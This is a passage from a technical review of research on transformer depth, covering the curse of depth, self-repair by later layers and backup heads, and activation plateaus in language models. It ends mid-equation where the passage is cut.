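Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, blame weak deep layers on the practice of normalising before each sublayer, known as Pre-LN. (Wenfang Sun led this work, and Qi Sun led the experiments on rearranged layers.) With $f$ for a sublayer and $x$ for its input, the derivative of the sublayer's result is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\Big(x + f(\mathrm{Norm}(x))\Big) = I + \frac{\partial f}{\partial\,\mathrm{Norm}(x)}\cdot\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{Norm}(x)}{\partial x}$$

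Normalisation divides by $\sigma$, the size of the stream, so the last factor shrinks as the stream grows. The derivative then approaches the identity matrix $I$, the derivative of a layer that passes its input on unchanged. Wenfang Sun and colleagues found that the derivatives in Llama 2 7B moved closer to the identity with depth.

A layer with a derivative near the identity can still change its input a lot, though. A layer that adds the same large vector to every input has a derivative of exactly $I$, and deleting it could severely harm the model's performance.

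Their theory also seems to overstate how fast the stream grows. According to the abstract, its variance $\sigma^2$ grows exponentially with depth, and the argument that deep layers approach the identity relies on this. But under their lemma, the variance grows by a factor of about $1 + 1/\sigma$ per layer, which adds about $\sigma$ each time, so it grows only with the square of the depth. The variance does grow with depth, though, and *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) also found higher variance at the last layer of deeper models.

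The experimental evidence is stronger than the theory. Wenfang Sun's group trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in whether normalisation came before each sublayer (Pre-LN) or after it (Post-LN). In the Pre-LN model, removing a single layer after the first usually caused negligible loss on easy science questions. In the Post-LN model, the early layers were dispensable but the deep ones were critical. BERT-Large, also a Post-LN model, showed the same pattern on a reading test. The position of normalisation can therefore determine which layers are dispensable, at least in a small model.

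Their remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, divides the normalised input of layer $l$ by $\sqrt{l}$. Deeper layers then write smaller vectors, and the stream grows more slowly. In the 130M model, this kept the final layer's variance at about 25, versus up to 175 without it. Perplexity improved at every size in their main comparison, for example from 17.02 to 15.71 in a billion-parameter model.

In the 130M model, deleting deep layers lowered accuracy more with the remedy than without it, and the damage was more even across layers. But the paper reports this test with the remedy for no other language model.

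*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025) found no sign that LayerNorm Scaling made better use of late layers in larger models, with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. One of its measures was the depth score, an average of the layer numbers weighted by how much skipping each layer affects the processing of later tokens. LayerNorm Scaling lowered the score, and models trained with it reached their best accuracy at an earlier layer than ordinary models. The depth score doesn't measure how much accuracy falls when a layer is deleted, so this result doesn't strictly contradict the one from the 130M model.

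The result may be disappointing partly because the remedy also shrinks the deep layers' own output. In the simple model with independent updates, the hundredth update is 10% as long as the stream. Dividing layer $l$'s update by $\sqrt{l}$ reduces the stream's length at that point to about 2.3, but it also reduces the hundredth update's length to 0.1, or about 4% of the stream's. Slower growth therefore doesn't by itself give late layers more influence, and any such benefit has to come from what they learn during training.

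Kapl's group made late layers contribute more by growing the model during training. They started with a few layers and repeatedly inserted copies of the model's middle layers. Skipping late layers then reduced performance more than in an ordinarily trained model of the same final design, and the better of two growth methods raised the 1.7B model's score on maths word problems from 13.8% to 18.6%. Training history therefore matters as well as normalisation, so it is hard to call Pre-LN the single root cause.

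*LayerRoPE* (2026) tested much deeper networks, up to 512 layers. Ordinary Pre-LN models stopped improving after 256 layers, and models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96. Models using a new method that widens the residual stream instead of damping it kept improving almost steadily up to 512 layers.

### Important for this token, unimportant for the next

Csordás and colleagues examined what the later layers do in trained models. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and used ten random GSM8K problems for most of their measurements.

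They first divided the length of each layer's update by the length of the stream that it joins:

$$\frac{\|a_l + m_l\|}{\|h_l\|}$$

The ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half of the network, fell sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. Norm growth alone would produce a gradual decline, so the sharp drop suggests that the layers also learn to do something different after the middle.

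The direction of the updates relative to the stream changed at the same place. A cosine similarity near zero between update and stream means that the layer writes something new, a negative value means that it erases part of what is there, and a positive value means that it strengthens what is there. The values started near zero, were mostly positive for a stretch, and were then largely negative until around the middle, where they became positive. Late updates are therefore shorter and better aligned with the stream, and both properties make them change its direction less. Csordás and colleagues warn that a layer may write and erase at the same time, in which case the cosine similarity misses the new part.

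The pattern is common but not universal. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) found the same general trends in most of the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama models they tested. The clearest exception in the Csordás study was Qwen 3 32B, whose early layers contributed less than its late ones.

To see which layers build on one another, Csordás's group skipped one layer at a time and measured how much each later layer's update changed. With a bar for the run that skips a layer, the measure for a later layer $l$ is

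$$\frac{\|(h_{l+1} - h_l) - (\bar{h}_{l+1} - \bar{h}_l)\|}{\|h_{l+1} - h_l\|}$$

This measure is zero if skipping an earlier layer leaves layer $l$'s update unchanged. Skipping a second-half layer disturbed later updates much less than skipping a first-half layer, but it changed the output probabilities about as much. The second-half layers therefore matter for the prediction but work largely independently of one another.

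The group then skipped layers only up to a random point in the text and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had very little effect on these tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top. For example, skipping layer 60 where the model is about to output "192" could change that number. If the layer were skipped only while the model processes the question, the answer would barely change, because later tokens use little of the layer's output there.

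Logit lens results fit this account, with predictions rapidly approaching the model's final ones from about the middle of the network. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mainly refines the prediction for the current token and does not compute intermediate results for use elsewhere. Siji and colleagues found the same difference between early and late layers in ProGen, a family of protein models that predict amino acids one at a time.

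Part of the difference arises because a late layer has fewer attention sublayers above it to carry its output to other tokens. The experiment also used fixed text, which excludes another way a late layer can affect later tokens. When a model writes its own answer, each token it chooses becomes part of the input for the tokens after it, so a late layer can affect them by changing that choice.

The small number of prompts is another limitation. The researchers took the largest effect over all positions and prompts to avoid missing layers that the model uses only occasionally. But ten maths problems may not include one for which the model needs a particular layer, and they provide little evidence about other kinds of text.

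### Do larger models use their extra layers differently?

Csordás and colleagues also compared two separately trained models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B with 28 layers and Qwen 2.5 14B with 48. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller one's. Layers matched best at the same relative depth, so a layer halfway up one model matched a layer about halfway up the other. The researchers take this to mean that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers, with each layer making a smaller change.

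This agrees with the smaller angles that Liu's group found in deeper Pythia models, but it comes from a single pair of models. A linear map can also match most of a vector while missing a small part that only the larger model computes.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extends the comparison to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It defines effective depth in three ways. One is the layer where the cosine similarity between a layer's update and the residual stream switches from negative to positive. The other two use the logit lens to find the layer where predictions come close to the model's final ones.

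The table gives each model's effective depth on GSM8K, measured by cosine similarity, as a share of its total layers. It compares each base model with a version trained on long written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1.

| Model size | Number of layers | Base model | After long-reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 61% | 61% |
| 7B | 28 | 43% | 61% |
| 14B | 48 | 65% | 65% |
| 32B | 64 | 73% | 67% |

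The share doesn't rise consistently with model size or reasoning training. Hu and colleagues infer that reasoning models do better because they write longer chains of reasoning, not because they compute more deeply for each token.

The measures of effective depth are rough. For the 32B base model on GSM8K, effective depth was 73% by cosine similarity but over 90% by either logit-lens measure. For the 1.5B reasoning model, it was layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on a harder maths test by the same logit-lens measure. Hu's group acknowledge this instability. A layer beyond the effective depth may still be needed, because the late layers in Llama 3.1 70B affected the current prediction.

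Models did not consistently use more depth on harder problems. Hu and colleagues found similar values for everyday sentence completion, school maths and competition maths. Csordás's group found that the depth score did not rise with harder maths problems or with questions that take more steps to answer. They used 20 examples per level.

Curth and colleagues used a more controlled task and got a partly different result. Models read a chain of two to ten family relations and had to name the resulting relation in one token. In some of the larger models, including Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the logit lens began to show correct answers several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. The two earlier studies averaged over many tokens, which may have hidden the effect. Some models probably use more of their depth on harder problems, but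 the evidence is limited for models not specially trained on the task.

### A small update can still decide the answer

A layer can change the model's answer even when its update is short compared with the stream, because the answer can depend on a single direction in the stream. Suppose the stream has a length of 100 and its component along one direction determines whether the model favours "192" or "182". Without a certain layer, that component is −2 and the model favours "182". The layer adds a vector of length 5 along that direction, which turns the stream by only 2.9 degrees but raises the component to +3, so the model now favours "192".

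Small updates can have substantial effects. The late layers of Llama 3.1 70B change the residual stream much less than the early layers do, but they matter about as much for the current prediction. Conversely, GPT-2's MLP updates are largest in the final layers, yet swapping the last two layers does little harm.

A typical middle layer makes only a small update, so deleting it leaves the next layer with input close to what it usually receives. This doesn't explain why the output changes so little even when the missing update was important. In that case, later layers may be making up for its absence.

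## Do later layers make up for what was removed?

Researchers call it self-repair when later layers respond to a missing output and offset part of the loss. They first found it in attention heads. An attention sublayer has several heads that run in parallel, each with its own weights and each adding its own vector to the residual stream.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Their paper, *Interpretability in the Wild*, describes a few "name mover" heads that attend from the last position back to "Mary" and raise its logit. When the researchers ablated these heads, other heads, which they called backup name movers, made up for much of the lost effect on the logit.

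Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this takeover in more detail in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They removed the three main name movers and tracked the margin, which is the logit for the right name minus the logit for the other name. The margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backup heads' outputs at their normal values to stop them from responding, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response did protect the answer.

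Backup heads are hard to find because removing one from the intact model may change almost nothing. Gong's group instead measured how much more removing each head matters once the name movers are gone. This ranking placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The method was much less informative on other groups of heads. Its scores agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

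Backup heads explain only part of the compensation. *Copy Suppression*, a 2023 paper by McDougall and colleagues, describes a head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the logit of whatever token the model is about to predict. Once the name movers have written "Mary" into the residual stream, this head attends to "Mary" in the text and lowers its logit. Without the name movers' signal, the head attends about equally to both names and suppresses "Mary" less, which offsets part of the drop in its logit caused by removing the name movers.

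### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a much larger Chinchilla-style model with 32 layers and seven billion parameters. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they measured an attention sublayer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top prediction, and the total effect of resample-ablating that sublayer.

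For most layers and prompts, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, since an ablation may also break later components.

To find out why, they measured every later sublayer's direct effect before and after the ablation. In one example, ablating attention in layer 18 made attention in layer 20 contribute substantially more, while the other attention sublayers hardly changed. Many later MLPs that had been lowering the top token's logit lowered it less after the ablation. McGrath's team named the compensation by another attention sublayer the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads to replace lost ones. Other researchers often use the name for self-repair in general.

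The two responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. For example, ablating a sublayer that contributed 2 logits to "baseball" would lower that logit by only about 0.6. On average, repair was incomplete at every layer after layer 13.

The later layers' response was also highly predictable at some depths. At layer 23, a linear fit on the ablated sublayer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in that response across prompts. This figure measures how predictable the response was, not how much of the loss the later layers restored. If they always restored exactly a fifth of the loss, the fit would explain 100% of the variance.

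The relationship was weak at both ends of the network. Early sublayers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, so later layers had little direct contribution to restore. The last sublayers have few or no layers after them that could respond.

### Taking over and suppressing less

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show that two quite different mechanisms can hide the effect of an ablation. One component contributes $x$, which normally equals $u$, and a later component contributes $f(x,u)$, so the output is

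$$y = x + f(x,u)$$

Setting $x$ to zero leaves the output unchanged in both of these cases:

| Later component | Output normally | Output after setting $x$ to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Backup: contributes $u$ only if $x$ is missing | $u + 0 = u$ | $0 + u = u$ |
| Erasure: always contributes $-x$ | $u - u = 0$ | $0 + 0 = 0$ |

In real models, erasure is usually partial. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, describe a case where a later component cancels 70% of an earlier one's contribution. Suppose a head adds 1 logit and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7, so the head's net contribution is only 0.3. Zero-ablating the head removes both effects, and the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. By the usual measure, later layers have repaired 0.7 logits, but no component has taken over the head's work.

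In the Chinchilla-style model, later attention sublayers accounted for more of the response when McGrath's team ablated an earlier layer. When the team ablated layer 23, where self-repair was the most predictable in the study, there was hardly any takeover, and almost all of the response came from MLPs that suppressed the token less.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also occurs outside such narrow tasks. They resample-ablated individual heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models on ordinary text, using a million tokens from the Pile for the GPT-2 and Pythia models. For each head, they compared the actual change in the correct next token's logit with the change expected from the head's direct effect alone:

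$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE$$

For example, if a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, even when averaged over the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. But the amount varied greatly between heads, and between tokens for the same head. Later components restored very little on some tokens and more than made up for the loss on others, so that the model predicted the correct token better without the head. Removing a single head did not give cleaner results than removing a whole attention sublayer, though Rushing and Nanda had thought it might. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single, simple mechanism.

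Rushing and Nanda also traced some of the MLP response to individual neurons. A neuron is one of the numbers that an MLP computes between its two matrix multiplications, and it adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the stream. The last MLP of Llama 7B has 11,008 neurons. When they ablated one head shortly before it, the most helpful neuron offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. In the GPT-2 and Pythia models they examined, the most helpful neurons had usually been suppressing the correct token and suppressed it less after the ablation.

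Different neurons compensated for the removal on different tokens. In Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Roughly 40% of the neurons in the final MLP also changed their contributions by small amounts that partly cancelled out, so a few erasure neurons cannot fully explain the compensation.

### Repair through normalisation

Even heads in the last layer of Pythia 1B showed self-repair. Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so no attention sublayer or MLP comes after these heads, and only the final normalisation can compensate for removing them.

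Normalisation divides the stream by its size, which is $S$ in the normal run and $S'$ after the ablation. Removing a head that points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so $S'$ is smaller than $S$. Dividing by a smaller number then enlarges everything that remains. For a head in the last layer of such a model, the new logit is

$$\text{logit}' = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\text{logit} + \Delta DE\right)$$

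and the change is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. Then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = 0.02 \times 15 + 1.02 \times (-0.5) = 0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$$

The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output.

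The ratio depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia 160M, chosen because it showed the effect clearly, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all tokens under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in the same layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even when that head had been supporting the token.

Rushing and Nanda measure the repair due to normalisation as a share of the head's direct effect and estimate it at about 30%, with values for individual tokens limited to between 0 and 100%. Elsewhere in the paper, they give 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. They warn that the number is only a rough indication.

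Normalisation seems to matter less when researchers measure the difference between two logits. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed ten heads that help GPT-2 XL choose the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Self-repair restored 0.97 logits of the margin between the two names. Changes in other heads and MLPs contributed 0.51 of this, weaker copy suppression 0.32, and normalisation 0.14. A 2% increase would add only 0.09 to the intact margin of about 4.5 logits, compared with 0.30 to a single logit of 15.

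The final rescaling also cannot explain Lad and colleagues' finding that a model's top prediction usually stays the same after a deletion. It multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so their order does not change. If removing a head leaves the correct token at 14.5 and an incorrect token at 14.8, multiplying both by 1.02 gives 14.8 and 15.1, and the incorrect token still ranks first.

### Does an ablation switch the repair on?

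Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that ablation reveals a relationship that already exists in the intact model. The term "self-repair" suggests instead that later components detect damage and react to it.

Researchers asked four instruction-tuned models with seven to nine billion parameters whether short factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. For each statement, the researchers gradually moved these neurons from their normal values to those they take on a matching statement with the opposite answer. They then measured the contribution of later parts of the model, mostly single neurons, to the verdict.

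If a later component switched on only after the signal failed, its contribution would stay flat at first and then rise. Instead, the contributions followed roughly straight lines:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 in the normal run, 0 when the neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when they have the values for the opposite answer. A component with $\text{own} = 1$ and $\gamma = -3$ contributes −2 in the normal run and +1 when $\lambda$ is 0, so its contribution rises by 3 without anything switching on.

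Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 contributed more to the correct verdict as the signal weakened, and 16 contributed less. Lines fitted to three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the contributions at two intermediate values fairly well. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads tested on the Mary and John task followed the same rule, all contributing more as the signal weakened.

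Ahmad and colleagues describe repair as the release of opposition that was already present before the ablation. That fits MLP erasure and copy suppression well, but it fits the backup name movers less well. In Gong's measurements, those heads supported the correct name before the ablation and supported it more strongly afterwards. A linear response rules out a sudden switch, but a head that does more in proportion to the loss is still compensating for it.

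The evidence is also limited to one true-or-false task and one circuit in GPT-2. The researchers chose the later components for promoting or suppressing words about truth and falsehood, so the 52-to-16 split may not hold for components in general.

### Larger models can repair less

Gupta and colleagues compared self-repair in six Pythia models, again using sentences where the model must choose between two names. They removed enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to take away 0.5 logits of direct contribution, then measured how much the margin between the two names fell.

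| | Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Offset by the rest of the model | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Actual fall in the margin | −0.05 | 0.38 |
| Copy suppression in the intact model | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The smallest model more than made up for the loss, while in the largest model about three quarters of the loss reached the output. One reason is that the smallest model normally suppresses the right name more strongly, so it has more suppression to release. The net response of the other heads was also much weaker in the larger models.

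Individual heads in the 12B model still helped compensate for the removal. In a separate test, the researchers removed 0.85 logits of direct contribution, and the margin fell by 0.58. When they also prevented selected backup heads from responding, the margin fell by 0.88. Yet the direct contributions of all the responding heads rose by only 0.07 logits in total. Gupta's group suggest that some heads' responses cancel others', but they have not tested this.

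These results fit poorly with the idea that self-repair is the main source of layer robustness. If it were, models that repair less should be more fragile. But Lad and colleagues found that models with more layers tolerate deletions and swaps better, and larger Pythia models generally have more layers. The comparison is loose, though, because Lad and colleagues removed whole layers on general text, while the self-repair study removed selected heads on a single task.

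### How much of whole-layer robustness can this explain?

Most of the evidence for self-repair comes from ablating attention alone. Deleting a whole layer also removes its MLP and any repair that MLP might have provided.

A more serious limitation is that these studies mostly measure direct effects on the final logits. Many layers in the first half of a model matter mainly because later layers use their output. Suppose such a layer has a direct effect of only 0.05 logits. Restoring 70% of that recovers 0.035 logits, which cannot explain why the model still works without the layer. Later layers would also have to replace the intermediate information it supplied, or work without it. McGrath's team raise the possibility that the Hydra effect restores such information, but did not test this.

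*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about whole layers. In five of the seven model families studied, including Llama 3 and Mistral, neighbouring layers partly cancelled each other's updates. The cosine similarity between their updates was typically between −0.15 and −0.3, and the effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the network.

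One experiment changed the strength of a layer's update in the next layer's input to test whether the next layer responds to it. Doubling the update made the next layer's output oppose it more. Removing the update could instead make the next layer's output point partly in the missing update's direction, especially early in the network.

A made-up example shows how much this could help. Suppose two neighbouring updates have the same length, and the second's cosine similarity to the first changes from −0.2 to +0.1 when the first is removed. Along the first update's direction, the two layers normally add $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$ of its length. After the removal, the second layer adds 0.1, so the total falls by 0.7. It would have fallen by 1 if the second layer's update had stayed the same, so the change offsets 30% of the loss.

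Patrawala and colleagues caution that the response to a missing update may involve a mechanism separate from the ordinary cancellation. They also found no consistent cancellation between neighbouring layers in GPT-2, the family that withstood deletions best in Lad's experiments. A model can therefore be robust without this kind of cancellation.

*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports a similar recovery in transformers that make predictions from tables of data. When the researchers skipped, repeated or swapped layers, performance could drop sharply at that point and then recover over the following layers. In one model, TabPFN 2.5, performance typically did not recover from changes to early layers, much as language models are fragile at their first layer. But later layers may improve a prediction whether or not an earlier one is missing, so recovery alone doesn't show that they responded to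 the damage.

If neighbouring layers can replace each other, removing two of them should do more harm than the two separate removals combined. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, found this pattern in four models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families. They removed layers in pairs and measured the increase in loss. Apart from a few critical pairs, usually the earliest, removing two nearby pairs together raised the loss by more than the sum of the increases from removing each pair alone. This excess shrank as the distance between the pairs grew.

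This is only weak evidence for self-repair, because loss may simply rise faster as the total disturbance grows. Su and colleagues attribute the excess loss to the computation removed with the layers, because the excess remained when they replaced a missing layer with its average update.

Other evidence seems to limit how much self-repair can happen in the second half of a network. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer there barely changes the updates of later layers, but self-repair requires those updates to change. Their result is compatible with self-repair if the changes are small overall but concentrated in directions that strongly affect the prediction.

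A direct test would delete a whole layer twice, once letting later layers respond and once holding their outputs at their normal values. If predictions were worse in the second run, the later layers' response would be compensating for the deletion. If they were equally good or better, self-repair could not explain the robustness, and the model might instead tolerate the deletion because the missing update was unimportant or because the disturbance fades as it passes through later layers. Gong's and Gupta's groups have run versions of this test on selected heads and found that blocking the response made the results worse.

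### Why would training produce self-repair?

Models normally run with all their layers, so the ability to compensate for missing ones seems like a waste of parameters. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused this ability in GPT-2. But McGrath's team also found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for the effect, though it might strengthen it.

McGrath and colleagues conjecture that backups could also develop without dropout, through a kind of "natural dropout". Training adjusts all the weights at once, and an update might occasionally break a component that other parts rely on. This would do less harm to a network with backups, so training might favour them.

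Rushing and Nanda prefer an explanation called iterative inference. On this view, the stream holds a draft of the prediction, and each layer adjusts it to reduce the remaining error. Several heads may be able to do the same task, and the first to do it also adds a signal that the task is done. If that head is missing, so is the signal, and a later head does the task instead, without any component having to detect the damage.

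Some of Rushing and Nanda's experiments support this. The backup name movers also copy names on ordinary text, so they do more than replace ablated heads. They began copying names when given the residual stream that the main name movers normally receive. Rushing and Nanda also fed some heads' outputs back into their own inputs, and certain heads then contributed less, as if their task were already complete.

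However, Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that self-repair seems absent in previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, and in induction heads, which continue patterns that appeared earlier in the text. Some tasks also need several heads to work in sequence, and a later layer cannot easily repeat the whole sequence.

Repair through weaker suppression could be a side effect of correcting overconfident predictions. When Gupta and colleagues applied the logit lens to the four smaller Pythia models, the preference for the right name rose above its final value partway through the network and then fell. In the two largest models, it was highest at the output. They suggest that smaller models learn stronger suppression to correct this overshoot. In the four models they followed through training, overshoot and suppression broadly developed together, but they did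 not test whether changing one would change the other.

Patrawala and colleagues propose a similar explanation for neighbouring layers. One layer may write several possible interpretations of a token, and the next may use more context to remove the wrong ones. For example, at the token "202" in "1,808,202", one layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove all but "million". They have not tested this idea directly. But the cancellation was absent early in the training of OLMo 7B and grew stronger later, so the model learned it rather than having it built into the architecture.

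## Do the layers that follow absorb small disturbances?

Deleting a layer could do little harm even if its update was large and no later component compensated for its loss. Trained networks may damp small changes to the residual stream, so that a slightly altered stream still ends up close to where it would have been. Unlike self-repair, which offsets the loss of a specific component, damping would shrink the error from a missing update as it would any other small error.

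### How a disturbance can shrink

Suppose the stream entering a layer is off by a small vector $\delta$. The residual connection passes $\delta$ on unchanged, and the layer's own output changes by approximately $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ holds the derivatives of that output with respect to the stream. The next layer then receives a stream that is off by

$$\delta + J\delta$$

so the disturbance shrinks only if the layer's response opposes it. If every layer removed 5% of the disturbance that reached it, 36% would remain after 20 layers.

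The architecture does not guarantee that later layers absorb small disturbances. Each later normalisation can weaken a disturbance and each later matrix can amplify it, as *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) points out, so the outcome depends on the learned weights.

Patrawala and colleagues computed $J$ for Llama 3.1 8B and averaged it with its transpose. About 3,000 of the resulting matrix's 4,096 eigenvalues were negative, so the layer opposes disturbances along most of the matrix's eigenvectors. But this count doesn't show that a typical disturbance shrinks. The average opposition to a random $\delta$ depends on the mean eigenvalue, which a few large positive eigenvalues could dominate. The layer's response also has a component perpendicular to $\delta$, which lengthens the disturbance.

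A disturbance can also lose influence without later layers counteracting it. If the stream doubles in length over the next ten layers while $\delta$ stays the same, $\delta$ changes the stream's direction only about half as much as before. Like correction, this dilution would help a model tolerate a missing layer, but it leaves $\delta$ in the stream.

### Activation plateaus

An activation plateau is a region around a normal activation within which small changes barely affect later layers or the output. To measure one, researchers take an activation $a$ from a real prompt and turn it by an angle $\alpha$ towards some direction $d$, keeping its length constant:

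$$a(\alpha) = \cos(\alpha)\,a + \sin(\alpha)\,\|a\|\,\frac{d_\perp}{\|d_\perp\|}$$

Here $d_\perp$ is the part of $d$ at right angles to $a$. They patch the turned activation back into the model and measure how far the output, or the stream at a late layer, moves from its normal value. If there is a plateau, this distance stays nearly flat at small angles and then rises steeply.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, described this pattern in GPT-2 Small. They rotated the residual stream vector at the last token of ten-token texts, just after the first layer. The KL divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, a large disturbance that moves the tip of the vector by 68% of its length. They found no such plateau when they started from artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution, so the robustness holds near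 real activations but not throughout the whole space.

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) confirmed this in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, using 1,000 disturbances from each kind of starting point. They also built more realistic artificial activations from components that a separate network had extracted from real ones. The plateaus around these artificial activations were still less pronounced than those around real activations.

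In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) again changed the last token's activation after the first layer, moving it in a straight line from its value for one prompt to its value for another. They used Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output changed little at first, jumped somewhere in the middle, and changed little for the rest of the way. They call the flat parts stable regions. Between prompts with similar meanings, such as two that ended in "mist" and "dust", the output changed at a fairly steady rate, which they take to mean that both activations lie in the same region.

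The jump was sharper in larger models across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. In untrained OLMo models the response was close to a straight line, and it sharpened during training, so the models learn these regions. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma. When they changed the stream after layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B instead of after the first layer, the jump was smoother but still clear.

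### More layers make flatter plateaus

The smoother jump at layer 7 could mean that deeper layers damp disturbances less, or that fewer layers remained to damp them. In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) distinguished between these explanations in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They varied where they changed the residual stream and where they recorded the response, keeping the distance between the two layers fixed. Plateaus became flatter and their edges sharper with every additional layer in between. Late layers had the same kind of effect as early ones, but a smaller one.

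They then froze the outputs of either the attention sublayers or the MLPs at their average over the whole path between the two prompts. Freezing attention made little difference, while freezing the MLPs removed the plateaus completely. Plateaus also remained in a version of the model without normalisation. That version was made by removing normalisation from an ordinary GPT-2 Large and then training it further, so its MLPs may have learned to do what normalisation had done. The MLPs' outputs were least sensitive to their inputs on the plateaus and most sensitive at the edges.

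These results depend heavily on one model and a few example prompts. But they suggest that middle layers should be easier to delete than the last ones because many MLPs follow a middle layer.

### Why damping would have to be selective

A network that damped every change to the residual stream would also damp the useful updates its layers write. Damping can help only if it removes errors and lets those updates through.

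One theory of why networks would learn to absorb small disturbances starts from superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than its stream has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the text, such as being in French, that the model represents as a direction. A stream with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, so additional features have to overlap. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1, a feature active at strength 1 along one also produces a reading of 0.1 along the other. If 25 features are active at strength 1, and each overlaps an inactive feature by plus or minus 0.1, the reading for the inactive feature would typically be about 0.5 in size.

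If later layers computed with such readings, the errors would feed into new features and grow. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) therefore includes an error-correction step in its theoretical construction. An MLP could do this by removing readings below a threshold and passing on stronger ones. This would produce a plateau, because a small disturbance in any direction would stay below the threshold.

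Plateaus alone are weak evidence for this theory. A commenter on the report by Heimersheim and Mendel argued that its results would follow even without superposition, as long as the model predicts correctly and represents features as directions. Heimersheim replied that some form of error correction still seemed to be needed, though not necessarily this one. The report also found that turning an activation towards another real activation breaks the plateau sooner than turning it in a random direction. Heimersheim later lost confidence in that comparison, after a follow-up study found that much of the difference might come from how the random directions were chosen.

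### Are some directions special?

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested the theory more directly in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. If a network preserves features and suppresses the rest, a disturbance along a single feature should push the output off the plateau more easily than an equally large one spread over two features.

They fitted an exponent $p$ to measure this. Suppose two perpendicular directions each break the plateau on their own at size 1. A disturbance with components $x$ and $y$ along them then breaks it when

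$$|x|^p + |y|^p = 1$$

With $p = 2$, the left side is the squared length of the disturbance, by Pythagoras' theorem. Only the length matters, every mixture breaks the plateau at size 1, and neither direction is special. With $p$ above 2, splitting a disturbance between the directions makes it less effective, so the pure directions are special. An even mixture has to reach a size of

$$2^{\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{p}}$$

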